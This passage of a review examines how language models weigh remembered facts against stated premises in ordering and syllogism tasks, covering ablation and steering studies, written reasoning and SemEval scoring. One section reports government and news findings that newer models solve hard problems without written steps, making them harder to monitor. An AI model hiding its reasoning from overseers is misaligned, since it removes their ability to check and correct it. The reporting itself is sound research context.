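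Learning many orderings at once can be difficult even without exceptions. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on separate chains of symbols and tested it on pairs farther apart than any in training. When the network answered directly, its accuracy on these pairs fell roughly in proportion to 1/B², where B is the number of chains. Accuracy did not fall when the network wrote out the chain first. However, the wrong pairs in this task always combined symbols from different chains. The network had to recognize which symbols belonged together, not which came first, so one rank per item would not have solved the task.

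How a model learned that whales are larger than goldfish makes little difference to the competition between memory and premises. A remembered sentence, a remembered length and a rank inferred from neighbouring pairs would all favour the same answer and conflict with the same reversed premises. The origin matters only for the claim that models do better on congruent problems because learning in the weights favours transitive inference. Researchers could test that claim by combining Cheng and Lippl's training with the conditions in ReCogLab. They would teach a model only the neighbouring pairs of an invented hierarchy, then give it premises that follow or reverse the hierarchy and ask about distant pairs. If the model still did better on the congruent problems, the advantage could not come from having read the answers in training.

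## How memory and premises compete inside the model

A model's answers can suggest that memory and premises compete, but they don't show which parts of the model are responsible. Researchers investigate this by changing a model's internal activity while it works on a problem and seeing which answers change. Two such studies have findings that seem hard to reconcile. One finds that remembered orderings and premises depend on separate parts of the model, while the other finds that "this follows from the premises" and "this is true" overlap inside the model.

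### Directions, attention heads and what removing them tests

While a language model processes a text, it holds a long list of numbers for every token, and each layer updates these lists. A *direction* is a fixed way of combining the numbers in a list into one number. Suppose a direction gives 4 for a piano, 3 for a suitcase, 2 for a shoebox and 1 for a thimble. Erasing the direction means changing each list just enough that all four objects give the average, 2.5. The model can then no longer use this direction to tell that the piano is the largest, but it may still be able to tell that a piano is a musical instrument, because the lists still differ in other ways.

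Researchers can read sizes from a direction, but this does not prove that the model uses it, since the information might be a by-product of something else. If erasing the direction makes the model worse at comparing sizes, however, its answers must have depended on something the erasure removed.

Researchers can run a similar test on attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They *ablate* a head by replacing its output with a constant, such as zero or the head's average output, so that it passes on nothing specific to the problem.

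Almost any damage might make a model less accurate, so a good experiment also erases random directions and ablates random heads for comparison. The evidence is stronger if one intervention harms recall but spares reasoning while another does the opposite. If the interventions harmed only reasoning, reasoning might just be more fragile than recall.

### Separate damage to recall and reasoning

Russin and colleagues carried out both interventions, first in ten small transformers with 32 attention heads each. They trained these networks on 100 orderings, one of which appeared in 20 percent of the problems, so the networks became biased towards it. When the premises reversed this ordering and the networks answered directly, accuracy was below 50 percent for all pairs except neighbours.

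The researchers then found the direction that best matched an item's rank in the common ordering and erased that direction in every layer. Accuracy from memory fell at every symbolic distance and no longer rose with distance. The networks also stopped favouring the common ordering when the premises reversed it. Their accuracy after written reasoning stayed largely intact.

When the researchers inverted the same direction, so that high ranks became low ones, accuracy from memory fell below 50 percent. When they overwrote the ranks with an unrelated random ordering, the networks' direct answers shifted towards that ordering, but answers given after eight reasoning steps matched it only about half the time, as expected by chance.

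Russin and colleagues looked for the heads that read premises by measuring how strongly each head attended to the relevant premises as the networks reasoned. Ablating the top two heads in each network sharply reduced accuracy after reasoning, on both reversed problems and new orderings, but did not change accuracy from memory.

Memory and reasoning were only partly separated across heads. When the researchers ablated each head individually, many ablations affected only reasoning, but some affected only memory and some affected both. In a second set of networks, trained differently, ablating two random heads harmed reasoning about as much as ablating the two that attended most to the premises. Reasoning in those networks seems to have depended on many heads.

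Russin and colleagues repeated the main experiment in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 4,096 attention heads, using the populations of countries, cities and US states. Erasing the rank direction again made the model less accurate when it answered from memory, but not when it answered after reasoning. Ablating the 32 heads that attended most to the premises during reasoning reduced accuracy after reasoning but had little effect on accuracy from memory. Erasing a random direction or ablating 32 random heads had little effect on either.

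The paper gives the sizes of these changes only in words and bar charts. Most bars are based on 90 problems, so a score of 80 percent has a standard error of about 4 points. A score described as "intact" may therefore have fallen slightly, though it did not collapse. The control for the heads used only one random set of heads, because each new set would have required generating all the written reasoning again.

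Unlike in the small models, inverting the rank direction in the large model did not push accuracy from memory below 50 percent, and overwriting the ranks moved its direct answers only slightly towards the new ordering. Russin and colleagues take this as further evidence that interference makes language models guess more rather than leading them to a specific wrong answer. The result could also mean that the model stores population information in other forms, which disagree with the altered direction.

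If remembered ranks cause the content effect, removing them should improve direct answers to reversed problems. It did in the small networks, where the bias towards the common ordering disappeared. Russin and colleagues also scored these answers in Qwen3-32B, but their description of the results mentions only that answers from memory became less accurate and reasoning was unharmed. This shows that the model needs the rank direction for recall, but it doesn't quite show that the direction causes the model's errors on reversed problems.

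The two tests also differed in how the model answered, not only in what they tested. The memory test used direct answers, while the test of the heads used written reasoning. The researchers chose the heads for what they did during that reasoning, so other heads might read the premises when the model answers directly, which is when the content effect is largest.

### Competition during learning

Recall and reasoning might also compete while a network is learning. Frank and colleagues (2006) found that people who took midazolam, a drug that temporarily impairs explicit memory, before learning an ordering later did better on pairs they had not seen. Each drug group had only 11 people. Russin and colleagues tried to imitate this by ablating the two premise-reading heads in small networks while the networks were using reasoning during training on one fixed ordering. Afterwards, the networks were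 better at recalling the order of non-neighbouring items and worse at working out new orderings from premises.

The researchers chose the training settings after looking at three of the ten networks. Recall improved in six of the other seven, both for pairs with an end item and for pairs without one. Ablating random heads also improved recall for pairs without an end item, though less. If reasoning crowds out memory, networks that reason during training should remember less than networks that don't, but they did not consistently remember less when the researchers varied the settings. The evidence for competition during learning is therefore weaker than the evidence that a trained network uses different parts for recall and for reasoning.

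### Validity and plausibility

In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) tested ten models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on 1,280 syllogisms, half with a plausible conclusion and half with an implausible one. For example, the premises that all canines are cats and all canines are dogs validly imply the false conclusion that some dogs are cats. In a separate task, the models judged whether single statements such as "some dogs are cats" were true in the real world.

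All ten models showed a content effect when they answered directly, ranging from 6 to 42 percentage points. Qwen2.5-32B recognized every valid argument with a plausible conclusion as valid, but only 61 percent of those with an implausible one. It rejected 98 percent of invalid arguments with an implausible conclusion and 68 percent of those with a plausible one. Its content effect, the average of these two differences, was 35 points.

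To find a direction for validity, Bertolazzi and colleagues recorded a model's activity at the last token before its answer. They averaged the activity over all the arguments the model labeled valid, did the same for those it labeled invalid, and subtracted the second average from the first. They found a direction for plausibility in the same way, using the true-or-false task.

They then used *steering*, adding a direction to the model's activity or subtracting it, to test whether these directions affected the answers. If the model was about to answer "invalid", they added the validity direction, and if it was about to answer "valid", they subtracted it. This changed almost no answers in the early layers but reversed nearly all of them in some late layers. Steering with the plausibility direction worked equally well on judgements of truth.

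The two directions were similar. The standard measure, cosine similarity, is 1 for directions that point the same way, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposites. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, it was between 0.48 and 0.64, averaged over the layers where steering worked well. At 0.6, moving ten units along one direction also moves the model's activity six units along the other. For comparison, Bertolazzi and colleagues found directions for two unrelated judgements: whether a request was harmful, and whether one category included another, as "trees" includes "pines". Their similarity to the validity direction was between −0.17 and 0.13.

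Steering with the plausibility direction could change validity judgements from "invalid" to "valid", and steering with the validity direction could change plausibility judgements from "false" to "true". In nine of the ten models, this steering reversed more than three quarters of the answers at at least one layer. In the tenth, Qwen3-4B, it reversed about half.

Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, those with more similar directions also tended to show larger content effects. An increase of 0.1 in similarity went with an increase of about 6 points in the content effect.

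Part of this association could come from how the researchers built the validity direction. They sorted arguments by the model's own answers, which already favoured plausible conclusions. The accuracy figures for Qwen2.5-32B imply that 67 percent of the test arguments it judged valid had plausible conclusions, compared with 38 percent of those it judged invalid. The average difference between two such groups would partly reflect plausibility even if the model represented validity and plausibility entirely separately. This contribution would be larger for models with a larger content effect.

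That cannot explain all of the similarity. When the models reasoned in writing, their judgements depended much less on plausibility, so the two groups were better balanced, yet the directions were about as similar as before.

The part the two directions share might instead represent a general tendency to accept what the prompt presents, not a confusion between logic and fact, and this explanation is harder to exclude. "Valid" and "true" are both forms of acceptance, and both directions are taken from just before the answer. Neither comparison task tests this well, because "harmless" and "includes the other category" are not forms of acceptance in this sense. A better control would ask whether a word is spelled correctly or a sum is right. If the directions from those tasks were just as similar to the validity direction, the overlap would have little to do with plausibility in particular.

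### Do the two findings conflict?

The experiments looked at different stages. Russin and colleagues altered the model's activity wherever the text mentioned a country or state, as well as the heads that read premises, so their results concern where the model gets its information. Bertolazzi and colleagues worked at the last token and found their effects in late layers, where the model is close to an answer. Even if the information comes from two separate sources, the model still has to give one answer, and a remembered ranking and a chain of premises could both add evidence for "true" along the same direction in the late layers.

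Qwen2.5-32B's direct answers to the syllogisms are consistent with this account. When the conclusion was plausible, the model accepted all valid arguments and 32 percent of invalid ones. When the conclusion was implausible, it accepted 61 percent of valid arguments and 2 percent of invalid ones. Plausibility raised both rates, as we would expect if it lowered the model's threshold for answering "valid" but left its ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones little changed.

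The combination could also explain why the directions stay similar when a model reasons in writing, even though the content effect shrinks. Similar directions allow plausibility to influence the verdict, but other evidence may outweigh it. In Qwen2.5-32B, activity after written reasoning fell into tighter groups, farther from the boundary between "valid" and "invalid". The same influence from plausibility would then reverse fewer answers.

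This explanation would reconcile the two results, but nobody has shown that it is correct. A model might also handle the two tasks differently, because many invalid syllogisms leave open whether the conclusion is true, while a complete ordering always settles it.

Both groups tested Qwen3-32B, so their results could be compared directly on that model. Researchers could ask it whether one state has a larger population than another, first according to the premises and then in reality, and measure how similar the two directions are just before it answers. If separate sources contribute to one verdict, the directions should be similar. Erasing the rank direction earlier should then remove most of memory's influence on the verdict. Syllogisms may be a poor choice for this model, because its content effect on them was only 6 points, the smallest of the ten.

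### Memory heads and context heads

Earlier research on competition between memory and the prompt mostly used single facts. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" A model can answer "Warsaw" from memory or copy "London" from the prompt. Yu and colleagues found that some attention heads favoured the remembered answer and others the one in the prompt. Russin and colleagues cite this work and that of Ortu and colleagues (2024) as earlier evidence of separate mechanisms for the two kinds of answer.

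Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, traced the process in GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019. In the early layers, the models mostly add information about individual words, such as a country's name. Later, attention heads bring the question's relation ("capital of") and then its subject to the last position in the text. Finally, other heads bring in one candidate answer from memory and one from the prompt, and the conflict arises when the two answers meet.

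They checked this by preventing the last position from attending to particular words. When GPT-2 XL was going to give the remembered capital, blocking attention to the false capital in the prompt made the right answer more probable. Blocking attention to the country's name in the false statement made the right answer less probable, which suggests that the model was using the name to recall the capital.

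The researchers ranked GPT-2 XL's 1,200 attention heads by their importance for each kind of answer. They called the top 5 percent for remembered answers *memory heads* and the top 5 percent for answers from the prompt *context heads*. Removing heads changed the answers of all eight models they tested. On average, removing heads that worked against the remembered capital raised its share of answers from 50 to 94 percent. Removing heads that worked against the prompt raised the share of answers from the prompt from 50 to 89 percent.

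Jin and colleagues concluded that these heads were universal, because heads they had found using facts about capital cities also affected other kinds of fact. In GPT-2 XL, however, removing heads to promote memory raised the share of remembered answers from 42 to 74 percent for official languages, but only from 42 to 53 percent for continents. Jin and colleagues also warned that the heads might have other functions and that removing them could damage those functions.

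In their experiments, when the prompt contained both the true capital and a false one, GPT-2 XL chose the true one 98 percent of the time. The model appeared to copy it from the prompt rather than retrieve it from memory. Memory may therefore help a model choose between statements in congruent problems, even when the answer itself comes from the text.

### Heads that change roles

A year later, Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that a head's role could depend on the prompt. They contradicted a model's memory of a capital city with either a single false sentence, as in the earlier work, or a coherent paragraph with made-up supporting evidence. In Gemma-2b, they switched off heads one at a time and measured how the probability of each answer changed. The table shows the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the prompt's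 answer in the single-sentence version. Changes are in percentage points.

| Head (layer, number) | False sentence: prompt's answer | False sentence: remembered answer | False paragraph: prompt's answer | False paragraph: remembered answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +18 | −3 | +4 | −3 |
| 15, 6 | +16 | −4 | +8 | −4 |
| 9, 3 | +13 | −8 | −17 | +9 |
| 13, 5 | +11 | −3 | −13 | +7 |

The last two heads worked against the prompt's answer when the contradiction was one sentence and supported it when the contradiction was a paragraph. Li and colleagues call all four "context heads" in the single-sentence case, but they would be memory heads under Jin and colleagues' definition, because removing them helped the prompt's answer.

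Removing more heads at once did not always have a larger effect. With the false paragraph, the probability of the remembered answer was 3 percent. Removing the most effective head raised it to 12 percent, and removing the top three raised it to 24 percent. Removing the top ten raised it to only 14 percent, although each of the ten had raised it when removed alone.

Li and colleagues use a simplified model with two layers and one head per layer to explain how this could happen. The heads form an induction circuit like the one Geerts and colleagues found, in which the second head uses information stored by the first to find what to copy from the prompt. The second head can also attend to the subject of a fact, such as a country, and produce the answer associated with it in training. The stronger of the two signals, from the prompt or from training, determines the model's answer.

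If the copying signal is stronger, both heads look like context heads. But if the researcher removes only the first head, the second has no records to search and produces the remembered answer instead. A head's function therefore depends on what the earlier layers pass to it, and removing both heads destroys the recall that the researcher wanted to promote.

The wording of a question can matter just as much. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the experiments of Yu and colleagues with 31 models. Qwen3-14B never preferred the remembered capital when the false statement was followed by a plain question and the cue "A:". It preferred the remembered capital 95 percent of the time when the question was replaced with a sentence to complete, beginning "Of course, the capital of". Fouilhé and colleagues did not remove any heads, so their results do not show which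 parts of the model produced the change. But a study that identified this model's "context heads" using only the first wording would describe a system that almost always follows the prompt, even though the model does the opposite with the second wording.

Fouilhé and colleagues also estimated which capital each model favoured at each layer. In every model family, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. This agrees with Jin and colleagues about where the conflict appears, although the roles of individual attention heads are less stable than they suggested.

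Research on how models recall single facts applies only partly to orderings. An attention head that only copies can supply the name of a capital, but not the order of two items that no premise compares. The heads that Russin and colleagues ablated read individual premises while the model wrote out its reasoning, but the model still had to combine those premises.

### How far one model's results extend

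Russin and colleagues erased ranks and ablated heads in only one large model, Qwen3-32B, and all three orderings they used were of population. The model might use different directions for weight or age. Even within population, ablating 16 heads impaired reasoning only for US states, and it took 32 to impair it for countries and cities as well. Countries with large populations also tend to appear more often in text, so erasing the rank direction could remove information about how familiar a country is. Erasing a random direction does not control for that.

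The role of particular attention heads may differ in other models. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) examined a related conflict, in which a model has learned two incompatible facts in training. The conflict appeared in the last few layers of all four models tested, but it was more concentrated in particular heads in some models than in others. The study tentatively suggests that different circuits retrieve different pieces of knowledge and that the prompt determines which signal is strongest, with no universal circuit for resolving such conflicts.

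Repeating the two interventions of Russin and colleagues in several model families would show whether the separation is general. For each model, researchers would need to find the heads with one set of prompts and test them with another that differs in both wording and relation. They should also score direct answers to congruent and reversed problems before and after erasing the ranks. If the accuracy gap between congruent and reversed problems shrank in most models while accuracy on random-string problems stayed the same, that would be good evidence that remembered rankings cause the content effect.

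## What written reasoning changes

A model that answers directly has to combine all the premises it needs before it produces a word. If it writes out its reasoning, it can combine them one at a time, because each statement it writes becomes part of its input for the next step. That should make it easier to follow premises that contradict the facts. But the same weights that store the real order also produce the reasoning, so memory can affect the steps as well as the answer.

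### A reversed chain, step by step

Suppose a thimble is larger than a shoebox, the shoebox is larger than a suitcase, the suitcase is larger than a piano, and the piano is larger than a fire truck. It follows that the shoebox is larger than the piano. To give this answer without written reasoning, a model must find the two relevant premises, link them, and override what it learned in training about the size of pianos, all in one pass through its layers.

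With written reasoning, the model can copy the premise about the shoebox and the suitcase, look for another premise that links the suitcase to something smaller, copy that one too, and draw the conclusion. Most of this work is finding sentences in the prompt. Memory could still cause an error at three points.

| Point in the reasoning | What the premises support | An error that memory favours |
|---|---|---|
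| Choosing the next premise | "The suitcase is larger than the piano" | "The suitcase is larger than the thimble", which is true in reality but is not a premise |
| Copying it | "The suitcase is larger than the piano" | "The piano is larger than the suitcase" |
| Giving the answer | "Yes" | "No", even though the written steps are correct |

Occasional errors add up over a long chain. If 3 percent of copied premises were wrong, an argument from two premises would have no copying errors 94 percent of the time, and an argument from six premises 83 percent of the time. A model that checks its steps could do better.

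### Reasoning that stops too soon

Writing out steps improved accuracy on reversed problems in small transformers that Russin and colleagues had biased towards one common ordering. When these networks answered directly, they mostly scored below 50 percent on reversed problems. They had learned from worked examples to copy one premise at each step, and could write up to eight steps before answering. Their accuracy recovered as the number of steps rose. Items farther apart needed more steps, while congruent problems needed almost none.

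A simple model by Russin and colleagues explains this pattern. It is their algebraic strategy, except that a reasoner who runs out of steps answers from memory instead of guessing. The model is therefore a version of the premises-first account in which both the share of problems solved from the premises and the reliability of memory depend on symbolic distance. The table uses the same illustrative values as before. All figures except the distances are percentages.

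| Symbolic distance | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of finishing | 70 | 65 | 60 | 55 | 50 |
| Congruent accuracy | 92 | 94 | 96 | 98 | 99 |
| Reversed accuracy | 78 | 71 | 64 | 57 | 51 |

The gap widens with distance because the reasoner is less likely to finish and memory is more likely to favour the real order. The gap disappears when the reasoner has enough steps to always finish, assuming that memory affects only unfinished reasoning and not the steps themselves.

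Written steps help only if the model has learned to base them on the premises, and even the small networks did not always learn to do so. When every training problem used the same ordering, the networks never learned to override it by reasoning, although most of their training included worked steps. Such a network could get the relations in its steps right by recalling them, so the training did little to teach it to read them from the prompt.

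Time has a similar effect on people. Evans and Curtis-Holmes (2005) found that a time limit increased belief bias in syllogisms, as the model would predict if people answer from belief when their reasoning is cut short. Russin and colleagues also set memory against premises in their experiment on what aliens prefer. Participants learned one order of seven pictures, and on-screen clues then reversed it. Participants followed the clues in 72.5 percent of their answers, and less often when the pictures were farther apart in the order. Answers that matched the learned order were faster overall, but some of them may have been failed attempts to use the clues.

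More time does not remove the bias completely. The students who thought aloud for Evans and his co-authors had no time limit, yet those who worked from the premises towards an invalid but believable conclusion still accepted it about half the time. Russin and colleagues take this as a sign that content can also interfere with the reasoning itself.

### Language models with a token limit

Russin and colleagues measured how much the 22 language models reasoned in tokens. Each model wrote up to 1,024 tokens about a problem. The researchers then cut this text off at ten lengths, starting at 32 tokens, added the words "Therefore the answer is:" and scored the answer the same way as a direct one.

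Accuracy on reversed problems rose with the token budget in 98 of the 110 combinations of model and ordering. In 89 of them, it was at least 10 percentage points higher at the largest budget, 1,024 tokens, than in direct answers. The second count is better evidence because the first includes even very small increases. Neither count proves that memory lost its influence, because written reasoning also improved answers about people with arbitrary heights. Part of the gain on reversed problems therefore probably came from linking premises better.

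The researchers tested whether distant items needed more reasoning by finding the smallest reasoning budget at which a model reached 90 percent of its best accuracy. On reversed problems, this budget was larger at distance 6 than at distance 1 in 57 of 66 combinations. On congruent problems, it was larger in 52 of 89, not far from the half expected by chance. The models apparently needed to work through the premises less when the premises agreed with the facts.

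Those totals fall short of 110 because the researchers left out 44 combinations for reversed problems and 21 for congruent ones. In these combinations, accuracy at either distance was never reliably above 50 percent, whatever the budget. Each combination had only 20 questions at distance 6, and a model had to get 15 right to pass, so some of the failures could be bad luck. Even so, written reasoning of this length clearly did not raise every model's accuracy reliably above 50 percent.

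Qwen3-32B did much better. On reversed problems about US states at distance 4, it got seven questions wrong at the largest budget. The design has 60 questions at that distance, which implies an accuracy of 88 percent. In six of the seven errors the model was still reasoning when it reached the limit, so a larger budget might have corrected some of them.

In the seventh case, the model finished, and its reasoning correctly established that Indiana had a larger population than Florida according to the premises, but its scored answer was "false". This is the third kind of error in the table of the shoebox problem. One case cannot show whether knowledge of the real populations changed the answer or the model responded badly to the added words.

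An error by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct looks more like memory affecting the choice of a premise. The question was whether New York had a larger population than Alabama. The model correctly built one chain from New Jersey down through New York to Texas, and another from Kansas down through Alabama to Indiana. A premise that Indiana was larger than New Jersey put the Kansas chain above the other. Instead, the model joined the chains by writing that Texas was larger than Kansas, which is true but was not in the prompt. It identified the resulting loop but still concluded that New York was larger.

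The model might also have joined the two chains in the order it wrote them. Counting invented links over many problems would help to decide between this explanation and memory. If memory is responsible, the invented links should match reality more often than links invented in problems about arbitrary names match any fixed order.

Russin and colleagues counted how many of the necessary inferences Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct made. When the premises gave arbitrary heights, both models made at least 90 percent of them within 512 tokens, at every distance. When the premises reversed the populations of US states, Qwen3-32B still reached that level, but Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct fell short at every distance, and by more at longer ones. Its reasoning therefore got worse before it reached the final answer. However, the two sets of problems differ in their items and relation as well as in whether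 they conflict with memory, so congruent problems about the same states would be a better baseline.

### GPT-5.4 without a competing memory

Testing a model on problems where it has no stored knowledge to recall helps show how much of the remaining error comes from such knowledge. Jiang and Zhai tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at four reasoning-effort settings on their problems about lines of people, whose first names give no information about position. As in their other tests, each problem also had a form with some of the premises reworded. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and the average number of reasoning tokens, with the original form first and the reworded form second.

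| Reasoning effort | Accuracy, 4 to 1,024 people | Tokens | Accuracy, 2,048 people | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 / 82.6 | 0 / 0 | 67.0 / 67.5 | 0 / 0 |
| Low | 97.7 / 96.9 | 1,014 / 1,545 | 64.5 / 53.0 | 3,623 / 910 |
| Medium | 99.4 / 98.8 | 1,641 / 2,718 | 85.0 / 61.5 | 10,230 / 7,412 |
| High | 99.9 / 99.4 | 2,052 / 3,455 | 94.0 / 65.0 | 15,130 / 16,641 |

At medium and high effort, GPT-5.4 was almost perfect on lines of up to 1,024 people. At low effort, it gave the same answer to both forms of a problem in only 78 percent of pairs with 1,024 people. With 2,048 people, it made many errors on the reworded form even at high effort. None of the answers hit the token limit.

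The drop to 65 percent is not simply an effect of length, because the placement of the reworded premises also changed. In the shorter lines, these premises described one continuous stretch at the end of the line. With 2,048 people, Jiang and Zhai reworded about half of the premises at random positions. The original form did not change in this way, so its drop from 99.9 to 94.0 percent is better evidence of a limit on length.

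These scores show that a strong model can find and use information in a very long prompt when it has no conflicting memory. If GPT-5.4 made many more errors on a short reversed chain of animals, general difficulty in reading premises would be unlikely to explain them. The scores do not show that the model can follow a thousand premises in sequence, because one premise is enough to answer a question about the two ends.

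Unfinished reasoning again appears to be a major source of error for Qwen3.5-27B. With a limit of 24,000 tokens, the model was right on at least 99.6 percent of the problems it finished. When Jiang and Zhai counted unfinished problems as wrong, accuracy was 87.0 percent on the original form and 79.1 percent on the reworded one.

### Steps that support the believable answer

The results for syllogisms are less encouraging. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) used written reasoning as a baseline for a method that alters a model's internal activity. They tested six models with 7 to 14 billion weights on syllogisms about everyday categories. Their main score is accuracy multiplied by one minus belief bias, which they define as the difference in accuracy between problems where logic and plausibility agree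 and problems where they conflict.

On English problems, written reasoning raised the average score only from 58.1 to 72.0 out of 100. The improvement varied greatly between models:

| Model | Direct answer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 30.2 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.8 | 81.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51.8 | 69.9 |
| Ministral-14B | 63.9 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.3 | 83.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 79.4 | 86.8 |

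The score combines accuracy and bias, so a low score after written reasoning does not by itself mean that belief still has a strong influence. A model would score 72 with 80 percent accuracy and a bias of 10 points, or with 90 percent accuracy and a bias of 20 points.

Maraia and colleagues argue that written steps can contain the same shortcuts as direct answers. In one of their examples, the premises are that all flowers need water and that roses need water, and the conclusion is that roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but does not follow, because many things that need water are not flowers. A model might write that roses are flowers, that flowers need water, and that roses therefore need water, and then call the argument valid. Each of these statements about roses and flowers is true, but the model has used the conclusion as a premise. The scores cover only the final verdicts, so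 they are indirect evidence that models reason this way.

### Task, model or prompt

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Written reasoning helped in most of the tests on orderings and helped all six models on English syllogisms, but errors remained in both tasks. The results differ in how much it helped, which the studies measured in different ways.

Still, there are good reasons to expect written reasoning to help more with orderings. In a complete chain, a model that follows the premises accurately will reach the answer. To reject the argument about roses, however, it has to generate an example of something that needs water but is not a flower, and no premise mentions one. Banks found a similar contrast in people, whose beliefs swayed them only when the premises left the conclusion open.

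If this explains the difference, written reasoning should help more with valid arguments that have implausible conclusions than with invalid arguments that have plausible ones. Maraia and colleagues give the example of a valid argument that all things with fins live in the desert, dolphins have fins, and so dolphins live in the desert. As in a reversed chain, a model can get this right by following the premises even when the conclusion is implausible. Researchers could test the explanation by reporting the gains separately for the two kinds of argument.

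The task cannot be the only cause, because Bertolazzi and colleagues found that written reasoning made judgements about syllogisms much less dependent on plausibility. The model matters too. In tests by Maraia and colleagues, the score on the same kind of problem rose by 31 points for Qwen2.5-7B and by only 4 for Mistral-7B. Training a model to reason may also help. That would fit the contrast between Qwen3-32B, which has such training, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which reasoned only when prompted, but the two models also differ in other ways.

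The effect of the prompt is harder to isolate. Russin and colleagues told their models not to use outside knowledge, which may have kept facts out of the written steps as well as the answers. They also added "Let's think step by step" only for the models without training in reasoning, so the prompt varies with the type of model. Their study and that of Maraia and colleagues both include versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-14B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral-7B. Giving these four models both tasks, with the same instructions and token limits, would show how much of the difference comes from the task.

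### Newer models need fewer written steps

The results for direct answers may not carry over to the strongest models of late 2026, which can do more reasoning without writing it down. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's tests, gives a figure for one of these changes. Without written steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for the models tested earlier.

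A model that can do this might link several premises internally and answer a reversed chain correctly at once. But the mathematics problems did not require the model to accept false statements about familiar things, so they do not test this ability directly. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better reasoning without written steps to base models that predict text more accurately. Such models probably also know more facts, so their reasoning may have to overcome stronger memories.

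## Prompts, symbols and steering that weaken the effect of content

Written reasoning takes extra time and still leaves errors, so researchers have looked for other ways to keep content from influencing a model's answer. Some reword the prompt, some replace the words in a problem with symbols, and some alter the model's internal activity while it answers. They have tested reworded prompts on ordering problems, but they have tested the other two methods almost entirely on syllogisms.

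### A number line or a circle

Geerts and colleagues added one sentence to ReCogLab problems, telling the model to imagine all the items on a number line from smallest to largest or, in another version, on a circle. The model still had to give a direct answer.

Order along a line is transitive, but moving in one direction around a circle eventually leads back to the start. If "larger" meant "a third of a turn clockwise from" on a clock face, 4 would be larger than 12, 8 larger than 4, and 12 larger than 8.

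The models were more accurate with the line than with the circle, especially on reversed and shuffled problems. Among the Gemma models, this advantage grew with model size on reversed problems but stayed about the same on congruent ones. The exception was Gemma 1B, the smallest model, which did slightly better with the circle. Geerts and colleagues suggest that it was too small to use such instructions. They show the differences only in charts, without percentages.

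The line and circle prompts are almost identical in wording, and both direct the model to the listed items, so neither similarity can explain the difference. But some of the difference may come from the circle hurting performance rather than the line improving it. The circle prompt also says "from smallest to largest", so a model could treat the circle as a bent line with two ends and still get the order right.

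Neither prompt adds any facts, so if one sentence makes reversed problems easier, the models can link premises better than their usual direct answers suggest. Random-string problems could show whether the sentence helps with linking premises in general or specifically weakens the influence of memory. If it helped just as much on those problems, it would not be acting on memory. Geerts and colleagues included such problems in their test set but report the effect of the two prompts only for problems with real objects.

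Solved examples are also easy to add to a prompt. They brought Chinchilla close to perfect accuracy on the one-step comparisons of Lampinen and colleagues, but they are less reliable for syllogisms. In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave eight small models four solved syllogisms each. Accuracy fell in six of the eight, including a drop from 76 to 52 percent in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Their measure of the content effect rose in six models.

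### A competition to ignore plausibility

In 2026, SemEval, a yearly series of competitions in language processing, included a task on the content effect. Task 11 asked teams to build systems that judge whether a syllogism is valid, regardless of how plausible it is. In one training example, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion is that every canine is a mammal. The conclusion is true but does not follow, so the correct answer is "invalid".

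The organisers measured the content effect (CE) from a system's accuracy on four groups of syllogisms: valid and plausible (VP), valid and implausible (VI), invalid and plausible (IP), and invalid and implausible (II). CE is the average of four differences:

CE = (|VP − VI| + |IP − II| + |VP − IP| + |VI − II|) / 4

A system can have a high CE because it tends to give one answer, even if content has no influence on it. A system that always answered "invalid" would get every invalid argument right and every valid one wrong, so the last two differences would both be 100 and its CE would be 50. By comparison, a system that called every plausible argument valid and every implausible one invalid would have a CE of 100.

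The competition combined accuracy and CE into one score:

Score = Acc / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, report a system with an accuracy of 95.29 percent and a CE of 3.21. Its score is accuracy divided by 1 + ln(1 + CE), which is 95.29 / 2.44, or about 39. The competition's website instead describes the ranking as the ratio of accuracy to CE, which is undefined when CE is zero.

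The score depends heavily on where errors fall. The English test had only 191 syllogisms, about 48 in each group. One entry had a single wrong answer, which gave a CE of about 1 and lowered its score from 100 to 57.7. Another entry had four wrong answers but scored 95.8, because the errors were spread evenly over the groups and almost cancelled out in the CE.

Kartáč and colleagues also calculated how large a CE chance alone would produce. If a system is equally accurate in all four groups, with accuracy *a* written as a fraction and N problems per group, its expected CE is about

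200 × √(a(1 − a) / (πN))

This gives 2.3 on the English test for a system that is right 98 percent of the time. Only four submissions had a CE clearly larger than an unbiased system would show by chance. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to which of the more accurate systems were least affected by content.

### Looking up the valid forms

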